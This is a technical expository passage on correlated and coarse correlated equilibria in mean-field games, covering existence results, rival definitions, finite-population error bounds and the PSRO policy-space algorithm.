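Muller and colleagues draw a triangle whose points are the devices that send everyone the same action, with one corner for each action. Corners A and B are two of the Nash equilibria. The correlated equilibria in the triangle form the edge between these corners, which has no area. The midpoint of that edge is a coin toss between everyone playing A and everyone playing B. The coarse correlated equilibria fill 20/21 of the triangle. The equal-split Nash equilibrium isn't in the triangle because a device has to give players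 different actions to produce it.

*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that, in two-player games, some coarse correlated equilibria recommend only dominated actions. A small change to the Dominated-Action game produces such an equilibrium. Suppose B also comes in a damaged version, D, which is worth 0.05 less than B, and that wearers of B and D match each other. If a device tosses a coin to decide whether everyone is told to play C or everyone is told to play D, players who obey earn 0.95. A player who opts out can avoid the damage but will match the crowd only half the time, for an average of 0.5 at best. According to Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, knowing that average play approaches the coarse set therefore often tells us very little about what players will do.

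### When the sets coincide

If a single policy is better than all the others whatever the population does, the three sets shrink to one point. Muller and colleagues call a policy π* strictly dominant if J(π*, μ) > J(π, μ) for every other policy π and every flow μ. The gain from opting out in favour of π* is

E_{ν∼ρ}[ Σ_π ν(π) ( J(π*, μ(ν)) − J(π, μ(ν)) ) ].

No term in the sum is negative, and every term with π ≠ π* and ν(π) > 0 is positive. The gain is therefore positive unless, with probability one, the device assigns π* to everyone. Always assigning everyone π* is thus the only coarse correlated equilibrium, and hence also the only correlated equilibrium and the only Nash equilibrium.

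The paper's example is a mean-field Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating earns 3μ(C) − μ(D) and defecting earns 4μ(C), where μ(C) and μ(D) are the shares of players who cooperate and defect. Defecting always earns μ(C) + μ(D) = 1 more, so no correlation device can make anyone cooperate. Everyone earns 0 in equilibrium, although everyone would earn 3 if all cooperated. This does not happen in the Dominated-Action game because no action is best against every population. A always beats C, but B beats A when most players choose B.

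Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria also coincide when there are only two policies, as in a game with one state and two actions. A player who opts out and always plays B deviates only when the recommendation would have been A, so the gain is G(A, B). Similarly, the gain from always playing A is G(B, A). Both definitions require that neither gain is positive. The sets of approximate equilibria can still differ. A swap map can yield both gains, so an ε-MFCCE in such a game is only guaranteed to be a 2ε-MFCE in the 2022 sense.

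With two policies, the common set can contain more than mixtures of Nash equilibria, as the bar example shows. Koessler and colleagues found a class of games without a time dimension in which it contains only those mixtures. In these games, the costs come from a convex potential, a function Φ of the population shares y whose partial derivative with respect to the share of action a is the cost c_a(y). The main examples are congestion games, such as choosing a route through a road network, where the cost of each road never falls as traffic increases. Φ is then the sum, over all roads, of the area under the road's cost curve from zero to its current traffic.

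Nash equilibria are the minimisers of a convex potential. Let z be one of them. By convexity,

Σ_a (z_a − y_a) c_a(y) ≤ Φ(z) − Φ(y)

for every y. When the population is at y, the left-hand side is the expected cost of ignoring the recommendation and choosing an action at random according to z, minus the average cost of obeying. Now average over the draws of a device. If the device sometimes draws a y that doesn't minimise Φ, the right-hand side is negative on average, so opting out with the random choice z is cheaper than obeying. The cost of a random choice is an average of the costs of single actions, so at least one fixed action is also cheaper than obeying, and the device is not an MFCCE. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore draws only Nash equilibria. Koessler and colleagues also show that all of these equilibria have the same costs.

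The bar game also has a potential, as every game with one population and two actions does, but the potential isn't convex, because the first guests make the bar more attractive. The size of the population also matters. Koessler and colleagues compare their result with a theorem by Neyman (1997) about potential games with finitely many players and convex action sets. Under a similar convexity condition, correlated equilibria in those games are mixtures of Nash equilibria, but coarse correlated equilibria need not be.

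### Averaging a device

In rock-paper-scissors, the populations drawn from a coarse correlated equilibrium can average to the Nash equilibrium even if none of them is the Nash equilibrium. Each player meets a random opponent and earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. On average, rock earns the share of scissors players minus the share of paper players, and similarly for the other two actions. In the only Nash equilibrium, a third of the players choose each action.

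Suppose a device picks one of the three actions at random and recommends it to everybody. All matches between obedient players are ties, so obeying earns 0. A player who opts out and always plays rock wins, loses and ties equally often, and so also earns 0. The device is therefore an MFCCE. The average of its draws puts a third of the population on each action, which is the Nash equilibrium. Mixing the device with the Nash equilibrium in any proportion also gives an MFCCE, so the game has infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria but only one Nash equilibrium. According to Campi and colleagues, the same can happen in continuous time.

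Muller and colleagues call the averaging step marginalisation. The marginalisation of a device ρ is a policy that produces the device's average flow, μ̂ = E_{ν∼ρ}[μ(ν)]. Such a policy always exists if the transition probabilities don't depend on the population. μ(ν) is then linear in ν, so the average flow results when a share ρ_Π(π) of the population plays each policy π. The same flow results when everybody plays a single policy that, in each state, imitates a random player who has reached that state, taken over all draws of the device.

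In monotonic games whose rewards are affine in μ (a linear function plus a constant), Muller and colleagues prove that the marginalisation of an ε-MFCCE, if it exists, is a 2ε-MFNE. To see why, suppose that rewards depend only on the state and on μ, and that transitions don't depend on μ. Then J(π, μ) = ⟨μ^π, r(·, μ)⟩, where the brackets now add up over times as well as states. Let ν and ν′ be two independent draws of the device. Because rewards are affine, r(·, μ̂) is the average of r(·, μ(ν′)). The gain from playing π when the population follows the average flow is therefore

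⟨μ^π − μ̂, r(·, μ̂)⟩ = E[⟨μ^π − μ(ν), r(·, μ(ν′))⟩]

= E[⟨μ^π − μ(ν′), r(·, μ(ν′))⟩] + E[⟨μ(ν′) − μ(ν), r(·, μ(ν′))⟩].

The first expectation in the last line is a player's gain from opting out of the device to play π, so it is at most ε. Muller and colleagues bound the second expectation, the cross term, by ε as well, so the total is at most 2ε.

In fact, ε is enough. Since ν and ν′ are independent draws from the same device, exchanging their names leaves the cross term unchanged. Averaging its two versions gives

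½ E[⟨μ(ν′) − μ(ν), r(·, μ(ν′)) − r(·, μ(ν))⟩],

which is never positive in a monotonic game. The average of an ε-MFCCE is therefore an ε-MFNE, and the average of an exact MFCCE is an exact Nash equilibrium. If the monotonicity inequality fails by at most ε′, Muller and colleagues obtain 2ε + ε′, and the symmetric argument gives ε + ε′/2.

At an exact MFCCE, no policy gains by opting out, so a policy drawn from ρ_Π doesn't gain on average either, which means the cross term can't be negative. Strict monotonicity makes it negative unless μ(ν) and μ(ν′) are equal with probability one. The device must therefore produce the same flow every time, and everything it draws is a Nash equilibrium. This step doesn't require affine rewards. In the Hipster game, the only coarse correlated equilibrium always draws the even split. Rock-paper-scissors allows more than one because it is only weakly monotonic,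 with the left-hand side of the inequality equal to zero for every pair of populations.

Without monotonicity, the average of a correlated equilibrium may be far from Nash. In the Suits game, suppose a device tells everyone to wear A with probability 0.7 and everyone to wear B with probability 0.3. The average population is then 70% A and 30% B, and in that population those wearing B want to switch.

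If transitions depend on the population, there may be no policy that produces the average flow. Muller and colleagues show this with a hole-trap game. Players first go to one of two nodes, Left or Right. If the whole population is at one node, everyone moves on safely to Left+ or Right+, two equally good states. Otherwise, everyone falls into a hole and receives a large penalty.

A device that sends everybody Left or everybody Right, with equal probability, is an MFCCE, since everyone who obeys arrives safely. In its average flow, half the population is at each node after the first move, and half is in each safe state after the second. No policy can produce this flow, because a population that splits evenly between the nodes falls into the hole. Even without a sudden jump in the rule, the same problem arises whenever some of the players at a half-full node fall into the hole while everyone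 at a full node gets through.

### Continuous games always have an equilibrium

All three kinds of equilibrium exist in a game whose reward function r and transition probabilities p are continuous in μ. Muller and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists with a standard fixed-point argument. The other two then exist as well, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

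For each ν in Δ(Π), let φ(ν) be the set of best responses, meaning all ν′ that maximise Σ_π ν′(π) J(π, μ(ν)). This set isn't empty, because a continuous function on a simplex has a maximum. It is convex, because the sum is linear in ν′, so a mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Since r and p are continuous and we compute the flow forward in a finite number of continuous steps, J(π, μ(ν)) is continuous in ν. So if ν_k converges to ν and best responses ν′_k to ν_k converge to ν′, then ν′ is a best response to ν. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, there is therefore a ν* that belongs to φ(ν*). The population at ν* is playing a best response to itself, so ν* is an MFNE.

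Campi and colleagues prove that coarse correlated equilibria exist in continuous time, without starting from a Nash equilibrium. They describe the equilibria by linear constraints, as in a linear programme, and show that under continuity and growth conditions the set of equilibria is compact as well as convex. It follows that for any continuous criterion, some equilibrium in the set is best.

Hart and Schmeidler showed in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* that games with finitely many players and actions have correlated equilibria without any continuity assumption. Their proof is elementary and uses linear duality. A mean-field game may have finitely many states and actions, but its population distribution can take a continuum of values, and rewards can jump as it changes. Muller and colleagues describe extending Hart and Schmeidler's proof to mean-field games as an open problem. The original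 proof relies on players affecting one another when they change their behaviour, and in a mean-field game no finite group of players has any effect.

### Three games with jumps

Muller and colleagues give an example, "Reward for the few", in which no equilibrium of any kind exists. Players choose a or b, and only the less popular action earns a reward:

- If μ(a) < 1/2, action a earns 1 and b earns 0.
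- If μ(a) ≥ 1/2, action b earns 1 and a earns 0.

The tie at μ(a) = 1/2 goes to b, so the rewards jump there.

Suppose ρ were a coarse correlated equilibrium. When the device draws ν, the share of the population that earns 1 is min(ν(a), ν(b)), so obeying earns E[min(ν(a), ν(b))], which is at most 1/2. Always playing a earns the probability that ν(a) < 1/2, and always playing b earns the probability that ν(a) ≥ 1/2. These probabilities add up to 1 and neither may exceed what obeying earns, so obeying must earn exactly 1/2. The device must therefore draw the even split every time. But at the even split, always playing b earns 1, which is more than obeying earns. So no MFCCE exists, and by the chain of inclusions there is no MFCE or MFNE either.

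With finitely many players, the same rewards allow an equilibrium. Suppose 500 of 1,001 players choose a and 501 choose b, so that a earns 1. A player who switches from b to a makes a the more popular action and still earns nothing. In an infinite population, one player's switch doesn't change which action is more popular, so everyone who chose the losing action wants to switch. Making the rewards continuous also restores existence. If the reward for a fell steadily from 1 to 0 as μ(a) rose from 0.49 to 0.51, and b earned 1 minus that reward, both actions would earn 1/2 at the even split, so it would be a Nash equilibrium.

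"Reward for the few" has no exact equilibria, but it does have approximate ones. Suppose a device draws one of two population distributions with equal probability, for some small ε > 0. In one, a has a share of 1/2 + ε and b has 1/2 − ε. In the other, the shares are reversed. The smaller group always earns 1, so obeying the device earns 1/2 − ε on average, while always playing a or always playing b earns 1/2. The coarse gap, the largest gain from opting out, is therefore ε.

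A player who hears "a" assigns probability 1/2 + ε to a being the more popular action. Playing b then earns 1/2 + ε on average, while obeying earns 1/2 − ε, so switching gains 2ε. Since half of all recommendations are "a", G(a, b) = ε, and by symmetry G(b, a) = ε. A swap map that always does the opposite of the recommendation gains ε from each, so the swap gap is 2ε. The device is an ε-MFCCE and, in the 2022 sense, a 2ε-MFCE.

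Muller and colleagues call this device a 4ε-Nash equilibrium. The label is inaccurate because the device has two atoms and its swap gap is only 2ε. Neither of the two distributions is a good candidate for a Nash equilibrium, since the average return is 1/2 − ε and a player who knew the distribution could earn 1. As Muller and colleagues essentially note, under any population distribution some player could gain at least 1/2 by deviating. In this game, ε can therefore be small for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria but not for Nash equilibria. More generally, Muller and colleagues prove that every game in their framework has approximate correlated and coarse correlated equilibria for arbitrarily small ε.

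*Symmetry equilibria and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* (Rachmilevitch, 2013) considers games in which each player has finitely many actions. It shows that, under a mild condition on the rewards, a symmetric game of this kind has an exact Nash equilibrium if it has an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0. Games that treat players differently can have an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0 but no exact one.

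The other two examples are variants of rock-paper-scissors. In one, coarse correlated equilibria exist but correlated ones don't. The rewards depend on which actions anybody is playing:

| Population | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some players choose paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody chooses paper, some choose scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Everybody chooses rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |

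Here "some" means a positive share of the population. A player who hears "paper" knows that some players are choosing paper and would rather play scissors, so no MFCE can recommend paper. Given this, a player who hears "scissors" knows that the middle row applies and would rather play rock, so no MFCE can recommend scissors either. The device would have to recommend rock to everybody, but then paper would earn 1, so no MFCE exists.

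Players who must decide before hearing a recommendation can't use this information. If the device picks rock, paper or scissors at random and recommends it to everyone, obeying always earns 0. Each fixed action earns 1, 0 and −1 against the three possible populations, so opting out also earns 0 on average. The device is therefore an MFCCE.

In the remaining example, correlated equilibria exist but Nash equilibria don't. When everybody plays the same action, a single player who deviates gets the usual rock-paper-scissors rewards, such as 1 for playing paper against rock. When at least two actions are each played by a positive share of the population, rock earns 1, paper −1 and scissors −3. There is no Nash equilibrium because some player can always gain by switching, either to rock if the population is mixed or to the action that beats everyone else's if they all play the same one.

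A correlation device can combine the two situations. Half the time, it tells everybody to play paper. The rest of the time, it tells half the population to play paper and the other half to play rock. Players who hear "rock" know that the population is mixed and are happy to comply. Those who hear "paper" believe with probability 2/3 that everyone is playing paper and with probability 1/3 that the population is mixed. Their expected returns are

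paper: (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × (−1) = −1/3,

rock: (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3,

scissors: (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−3) = −1/3.

Nobody gains by disobeying, so the device is an MFCE. But if players who heard "paper" thought it any more likely that everyone was playing paper, they would switch to scissors, and if they thought it any less likely, they would switch to rock.

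## Do rival definitions agree, and do they hold for large finite populations?

The correlation device defined above draws a population distribution ν, which determines the flow μ(ν). In an older definition, Campi and Fischer let the moderator draw the flow itself. Other definitions differ in what a deviating player may know. All of them idealise games with many players, so it also matters how well they describe a game with a hundred or a million players.

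### Drawing the flow directly

Campi and Fischer's moderator draws a pair (π, μ) from a publicly known distribution ρ̄. The representative player sees the policy π but not the flow μ. The distribution is a correlated solution if it meets two conditions. The first, optimality, is familiar:

E_{(π,μ)∼ρ̄}[ J(u(π), μ) − J(π, μ) ] ≤ 0 for every function u from Π to Π.

This alone is not enough, because nothing requires the flow to be the one the policies produce. In the Hipster game, where players want to stand out, a moderator could recommend A to everybody and pair it with a flow in which everybody wears B. Each player would want to obey, but if they all did, everybody would be wearing A.

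The second condition, consistency, rules this out. For a given flow μ, let ρ̄(· | μ) be the distribution of recommendations that accompany it. This is a list of shares, one for each policy, so it is a population distribution. It has to produce the flow it came with:

μ( ρ̄(· | μ) ) = μ for every flow μ that the moderator may draw.

In Campi and Fischer's condition, the distribution of the representative player's state at each time t, given the entire flow from time 0 to T, must equal μ_t. Conditioning only on the flow up to time t would allow some impossible flows. Suppose players enter one of two rooms at time 1 and stay there at time 2. The moderator tosses a coin and sends everybody left after heads and right after tails, but pairs both recommendations with a flow in which each room is half full at time 1 and everybody is in the recommended room at time 2. Given only the flow up to time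 1, a player is in the left room with probability 1/2, which matches the flow, although the rooms are never half full. The whole flow reveals the result of the toss, so conditioning on it puts the player in one room with certainty at time 1, which doesn't match the half-full rooms in the flow.

### Why the two definitions agree

Muller and colleagues prove that Campi and Fischer's correlated solutions correspond to MFCEs. To get a device from ρ̄, which is the easy direction, we draw a flow μ as the moderator would and let the device draw ν = ρ̄(· | μ). By consistency, ν produces μ, so players receive the same policies alongside the same flows as before.

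In the other direction, we start with a device ρ, draw ν from it, draw π from ν, and record the pair (π, μ(ν)). If each flow comes from only one ν, consistency is immediate. But two population distributions ν_1 and ν_2 may produce the same flow μ, and then the recommendations that accompany μ follow a mixture of ν_1 and ν_2. We have to check that this mixture also produces μ.

The mixture does reproduce the flow μ, because transitions depend on the population only through the flow. The population always starts at μ_0. If the mixture has followed μ up to time t, the players using a policy π face the same transition probabilities as under ν_1 or ν_2, so they spread over the states in the same way. The population's distribution at time t + 1 is then a weighted average of two distributions that both equal μ_{t+1}, so by induction the mixture follows μ at every time.

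A player's return depends only on the player's policy and the flow, so every swap map has the same expected gain under ρ and ρ̄. Therefore, ρ is an equilibrium exactly when ρ̄ is.

Muller and colleagues call the correspondence one-to-one, which is slightly too strong. Suppose players choose left or right twice. If half of them play left-left and half right-right, half the players are on each side both times. The same is true if half play left-right and half right-left. One device tosses a coin to choose between these two populations, and another always gives each of the four policies a share of 1/4. These devices are different distributions over Δ(Π), but they have the same ρ̄. The correspondence is one-to-one only if we count such devices as the same, though no player has any reason to care about the difference.

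### Deviators who watch the population

A player who disobeys an MFCE chooses another policy at the start that depends only on time and the player's own state. Because real players may learn more as the game goes on, *Correlated equilibria for mean field games with progressive strategies* (Bonesini, Campi and Fischer, 2022) allows progressive deviations, which may depend on the whole history of the player's state and of the flow so far. The moderator still recommends ordinary policies, so only the deviator gains flexibility. Every correlated solution in this stricter sense is also one in Campi and Fischer's sense, but the converse does not hold.

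In a game with a single decision, players have nothing to watch before acting, so the two notions coincide. They differ if the Suits game lasts two days and the 80–20 device tells each player to wear the same item on both days. This is still an MFCE, but a deviator who watches the population knows after the first day which item is popular. A deviator in the minority can switch on the second day and earn 0.8 instead of 0.2.

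Bonesini and colleagues construct an explicit example in which the flow is random but players gain nothing from progressive deviations. Campi and Fischer's earlier two-state game shows how this can happen. In that game, effort raises a player's probability of staying in the same state by 1/4, and after each move the player earns the share of players in their own state minus the share in the other. Half the players stay idle because the correlation device does not reveal to them which state will fill up.

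With progressive deviations, these idle players can see after the first move which state is more crowded. In the simplest version of the game, this state then has a final lead of 5/32 or of zero, with equal probability, so its expected lead is 5/64. A player who is already there and makes an effort is 1/4 more likely to end up ahead by that amount rather than behind by it, which is worth

1/4 × 2 × 5/64 = 5/128, or about 0.039.

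If effort before the second move costs less than this (about 0.039), idle players will disobey and the equilibrium breaks down. If it costs more, they stay idle even though they can see the crowd. Players told to make an effort at that point know the final lead will be 5/32, so effort is worth 5/64, or about 0.078, to them. For any cost between 0.039 and 0.078, everybody obeys and the equilibrium withstands progressive deviations, provided that effort before the first move costs less than 1/16, as the original example also requires.

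Bonesini and colleagues consider still more flexible deviations, called open-loop, in which actions can depend on past random shocks and on extra randomisation. They prove that these bring no further gain if every state can follow every other whatever the player does, and if only finitely many flows can accompany each recommendation.

### Recommendations in instalments

A device can give all players less information, instead of giving deviators more, by revealing its advice one step at a time. At time t, each player receives only the part of the policy that applies at time t. A navigation app that updates its route during a journey works this way.

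Every MFCE remains an equilibrium when the device reveals the recommended policy one part at a time. A player can then use only the parts received so far to decide whether and how to replace each part. A player who has seen the whole policy could make all the same deviations, and at an MFCE none of them has a positive gain.

Giving recommendations in instalments also allows new equilibria. Suppose players can buy a ticket for 0.4 on day 1 and play the Suits game on day 2, when each ticket pays out the share of the population wearing A. A device tells everybody to buy a ticket and then tells them all to wear the same item, A or B with equal probability. If players hear both instructions on day 1 and the item is B, they know the ticket will be worthless and don't buy it, so the device is not an MFCE. If they hear the item only on day 2, the ticket's expected payout on day 1 is 0.5, which is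 more than its price, so they buy it.

A definition with signals that vary over time is therefore more general than the MFCE, but only if deviators are otherwise equally well informed. If they can also watch the flow, the two-day version of the 80–20 device is an MFCE but fails even when its signals come in instalments.

### Deviators who know almost nothing

The continuous-time coarse correlated equilibrium of Campi, Cannerozzi and Fischer is at the other extreme. A player who opts out can use only their own initial state and random shocks, so their actions are independent of the random flow. The advantage of obeying the moderator is that a player's actions can be correlated with that flow.

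The discrete-time MFCCE lets a player who opts out respond to their current state. This makes no difference if transitions don't depend on the population, because a player's state then depends only on their own starting point, shocks and actions, and carries no information about the draw. The deviator needs to consider only the average reward in each state over all draws, and a policy that responds to the current state is the best way to maximise it.

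If transitions do depend on the population, a player's state can reveal information about which flow the device drew. In an epidemic, for example, falling ill is evidence that many others are ill. Suppose a device draws one of two flows with equal probability, and a player catches the disease with probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. A player who can act on their own health can guess the flow correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a player whose plan is independent of the flow. If the reward for a correct guess is large enough, a device can be a coarse correlated equilibrium when deviators must use plans independent of the flow, but not when they can respond to their own health.

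### From N players to infinitely many

Campi and Fischer prove that correlated equilibria of large finite games approach those of the mean-field game if rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the population distribution. They take a sequence of games with a growing number of players N, each with an approximate correlated equilibrium that treats all players alike, and assume that the tolerance ε_N goes to zero. For each game they record the joint distribution of one player's recommendation and the flow of all the other players. Every limit point of these distributions is a correlated solution of the mean-field game. Muller and colleagues extend the result to coarse correlated equilibria by considering only constant deviations.

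The sequence may have several limit points. In the Suits game, suppose the device tells everybody to wear A when N is even and B when N is odd. Each recommendation is an equilibrium, but the sequence alternates between two mean-field equilibria as N grows.

The main step in the proof is to show that one player's deviation has a vanishing effect on the other players as N grows. Campi and Fischer compare two runs of the game with the same random shocks, one with the deviator's influence on the others and one without it. At the first step, the deviator changes the distribution that the others face by about 1/N, so few end up in a different state. Those few affect others at the next step, but because the number of steps is fixed, the affected share goes to zero. In the limit, the deviator therefore faces the same random flow as an obedient player, and the inequality for N players becomes the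 optimality condition.

Consistency follows from symmetry. If we know how many players are in each state but not which ones, every player is equally likely to be among those in state x. The probability that a given player is in x is therefore the share of players in x.

These results give a second proof, which doesn't use Kakutani's theorem, that mean-field correlated equilibria exist in continuous games. By Hart and Schmeidler's theorem, every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, and averaging it over all ways of renaming the players makes it symmetric. Campi and Fischer's distributions lie in a compact space, so a sequence of them has a limit point, and this point is a correlated solution.

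The continuity assumption is necessary. In "Reward for the few", a game where only the less popular action earns anything, the equilibria for an odd number of players N approach an even split as N grows, but the even split is not an equilibrium of the mean-field game.

### Using a mean-field equilibrium with N players

The opposite direction matters more in practice, because people usually solve a mean-field game to learn about a large finite one. To use a mean-field device with N players, we draw ν from ρ as before and then draw each player's policy independently from ν. The actual shares will differ a little from ν. With 100 players and a policy whose share under ν is one half, the number who receive it has a standard deviation of 5.

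Campi and Fischer show that the result is an ε_N-correlated equilibrium with ε_N going to zero, but they don't say how fast. Bonesini and colleagues prove the same for progressive deviations under further conditions. One condition is that the part of a recommendation that applies at time t may depend on the flow only up to time t + 1. The two-state game with an intermediate cost of effort satisfies these conditions.

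Muller and colleagues give rates. In the simplest case, transitions don't depend on the population, and rewards change by at most γ times the Euclidean distance between two population distributions. If ρ is an ε-MFCE and the game has T time steps, then ρ is a correlated equilibrium of the N-player game with tolerance

ε + (2γT/√N) (1 + 1/√(2N)).

The same formula holds for coarse correlated equilibria. It combines two errors:

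- By moving, a deviator shifts the population distribution by at most √2/N at each step. This changes their return by at most √2γT/N in total.
- The share of players in a state with expected share p has variance p(1 − p)/N. Adding up over states gives at most 1/N, so the distance between the actual and the expected distribution is at most 1/√N on average. This changes a return by at most γT/√N, and we have to count it twice, once for obeying and once for deviating.

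Suppose that going to an event gives a reward of |y − 1/2|, where y is the share of players who go, and staying at home gives 0. In the mean-field game, an even split is a Nash equilibrium because both choices then give 0. Here T = 1 and γ = 1/√2, so for 100 players the formula gives a tolerance of 0.151.

The true gain is smaller than the bound. With 100 players choosing at random, y is rarely exactly 1/2, and the average payoff from going is about 0.040. Players told to stay at home would rather go, and they make up half the population, so the total gain from this swap is about 0.020. With 10,000 players, the bound falls to 0.014 and the true gain to 0.002. Both shrink tenfold when N grows a hundredfold, so no general bound can improve on the rate 1/√N.

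This example depends on the kink in the reward at y = 1/2. In the Suits game rewards are linear, so random fluctuations in the shares cancel out on average and only effects of order 1/N remain. Assigning policies in exact shares also reduces the gain from deviating in the event game. If exactly 50 of 100 players are told to go, a player who joins them earns only 0.01, and the total gain is 0.005. But in a game with random transitions, the shares of players in each state fluctuate even if the shares of policies don't.

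The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps in the horizon. With γ = 1 and ten steps, it takes about four million players to bring the tolerance below roughly 0.01.

### Rare policies

If transitions depend on the population, early fluctuations affect later ones. Muller and colleagues still obtain a tolerance of ε + O(1/√N) when rewards and transitions are Lipschitz (they change at most in proportion to the change in the population) and the device has finitely many atoms. The bound also covers Nash equilibria, because a device that always draws the same ν has one atom. As far as they know, these are the first such bounds for mean-field games with finitely many states, actions and time steps.

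For devices with infinitely many possible draws, the proven bound is weaker, at ε + O(N^(−1/4)). With 10,000 players, N^(−1/4) is 0.1, whereas 1/√N is 0.01. The difference comes from policies that very few players use. The proof treats the players of each policy as a separate group. If a policy has a share of 0.01, a population of 100 contains about one player who uses it, and one player's path is a poor estimate of the average path. The error for ν is therefore of order 1/√(ν_m N), where ν_m is the smallest positive share in ν.

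With finitely many atoms, 1/√ν_m has a finite average over the draws, which affects only the constant. With infinitely many, the average may be infinite, for instance if the device draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives a share of U² to one of two policies. Muller and colleagues therefore treat policies with a share below a cutoff of order 1/√N separately. Together these policies add an error of order 1/√N, but a policy just above the cutoff may have only about √N players, so the error for its group is of order N^(−1/4).

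Muller and colleagues leave open whether the weaker rate ever occurs. It doesn't, because a different argument gives O(1/√N) for every device. We give each player an imaginary double with the same policy and initial state, who lives in an infinite population with flow μ(ν). Whenever a player and their double are in the same state, we couple their random moves so that they separate as rarely as possible. Given ν, the doubles are independent, and each is in state x at time t with probability μ_t(x). If there are S states, the absolute differences between the share of doubles in each state and μ_t(x) therefore sum to at most √(S/N) on average. This bound holds for every ν, however small some of its shares are.

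Let q_t be the probability that a player and their double are in different states at time t. Let L be a number such that a change of size d in the population distribution changes the transition probabilities by at most Ld, again adding up absolute differences. Then

q_{t+1} ≤ (1 + L) q_t + (L/2) √(S/N).

Since q_0 = 0, it follows that

q_t ≤ ½ √(S/N) ( (1 + L)^t − 1 ).

A single deviating player adds only error terms of order 1/N. Under any correlation device, each player's return is therefore within O(1/√N) of its mean-field value, whether the player follows the recommendation or deviates. The bound also holds when some policies are rarely used, because the few players who use them hardly affect the population.

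The number of time steps can be a bigger problem than the number of atoms. In the epidemic model with an infection probability of 0.8 times the infected share, S = 2 and L = 0.8. With 10,000 players, the probability that a player and their double are in different states after three steps is at most 3.4 per cent. After ten steps the bound has grown past 100 per cent and is useless, because a few extra infections at the start can lead to many more later.

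## Why restrict players to a short list of policies, and why does a payoff table then stop working?

Treating the population as infinite removes the difficulty of having many players, but there can still be too many policies to list. With 10 states, 10 decision times and 3 actions, there are 3^100 deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10^47. Algorithms for large games therefore often start with a few policies, find an equilibrium among them, and add more as needed.

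### Adding policies one at a time

The best-known method of this kind is Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017 for games with finitely many players. It is a form of population-based training, in which a learner trains against a growing collection of policies and not just against its own latest version. PSRO keeps a list of policies for each player and repeats three steps:

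1. Simulate the game for every combination of listed policies, record the average payoffs in a table, and use the table to compute an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which players may choose only from their lists.
2. For each player, search the full game for a best response, meaning a policy that earns as much as possible when the others play this equilibrium.
3. Add the best responses to the lists and start again, or stop if they were all on the lists already.

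The second step is manageable because the other players' behaviour is fixed, leaving a decision problem for one player. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, can often find a good solution even when the game has far too many states to enumerate.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players' lists contain only rock. The equilibrium of the restricted game is rock against rock, and the best response to rock is paper, so PSRO adds paper to both lists. The equilibrium is now paper against paper, and the best response to paper is scissors. Adding scissors completes the lists, and the equilibrium then gives each action a probability of one third. The best responses to it are already on the lists, so PSRO stops.

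When PSRO stops with exact best responses, its result is a Nash equilibrium of the full game. If a player could earn more by switching to a policy outside the lists, the best response would be a new policy and PSRO would continue. If there are finitely many deterministic policies, PSRO must eventually stop, because every round before the last adds at least one. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces this argument to the Double Oracle algorithm of 2003, which PSRO generalises by allowing estimated payoffs, approximate best responses and targets other than a Nash equilibrium.

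Users of PSRO hope it will stop, or come close to an equilibrium, while the lists are still short. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play in practice, even in very large games. Variants of the method have succeeded in the board game Barrage Stratego and the video game StarCraft.

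### A poor guide to the full game

Before PSRO stops, an equilibrium of the restricted game can be far from any equilibrium of the full game, because it only has to withstand deviations to listed policies. Zhang and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which two players each name a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by one. In the full game, the only equilibrium is for both players to name n − 1.

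Suppose the lists contain the numbers from 0 to m. The restricted game has only one equilibrium, in which both players name m. In the full game, either player could then win 2 points by naming m + 1, which is the unique best response. PSRO adds only this number, and the same thing happens with m + 1 in place of m. If the players spell out their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game has a short description but about a million policies. PSRO starting from 0 has to add all the others.

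Training against some other mix of the listed policies is not guaranteed to avoid this. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any rule that chooses the mix using only the payoffs between listed policies, and for any N, there is a game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N policies first. The result covers the solver that Lanctot and colleagues proposed, which gives every listed policy at least a small probability so that new policies don't specialise in beating a single equilibrium.

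The paper's own method, Global PSRO, uses information from outside the restricted game. In each round it trains several candidate policies and estimates how good the list would be with each one added. It scores a list by its population exploitability, which is the lowest average gain from deviating that any mix of listed policies can achieve when each player may deviate to any policy in the full game. On a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the estimated population exploitability after about 154 million steps of play was 0.046 for Global PSRO, 0.132 for the best of the other methods, and 0.193 for PSRO with the restricted Nash equilibrium as its target. So far, Global PSRO applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

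### The cost of the table

With more players, filling in the table becomes the largest part of the computation. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers four players, each of whose lists has grown from 9 to 10 policies. This adds 10^4 − 9^4 = 3,439 new combinations, so at 1,000 simulations per combination, updating the table takes about 3.4 million simulations. Training one best response typically takes about 10,000.

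Some variants therefore do without the table. In *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) adjust the opponents' mix while the best response is still training, using the results of the training games themselves. In two small poker games, this reduced the running time by a factor of 50.

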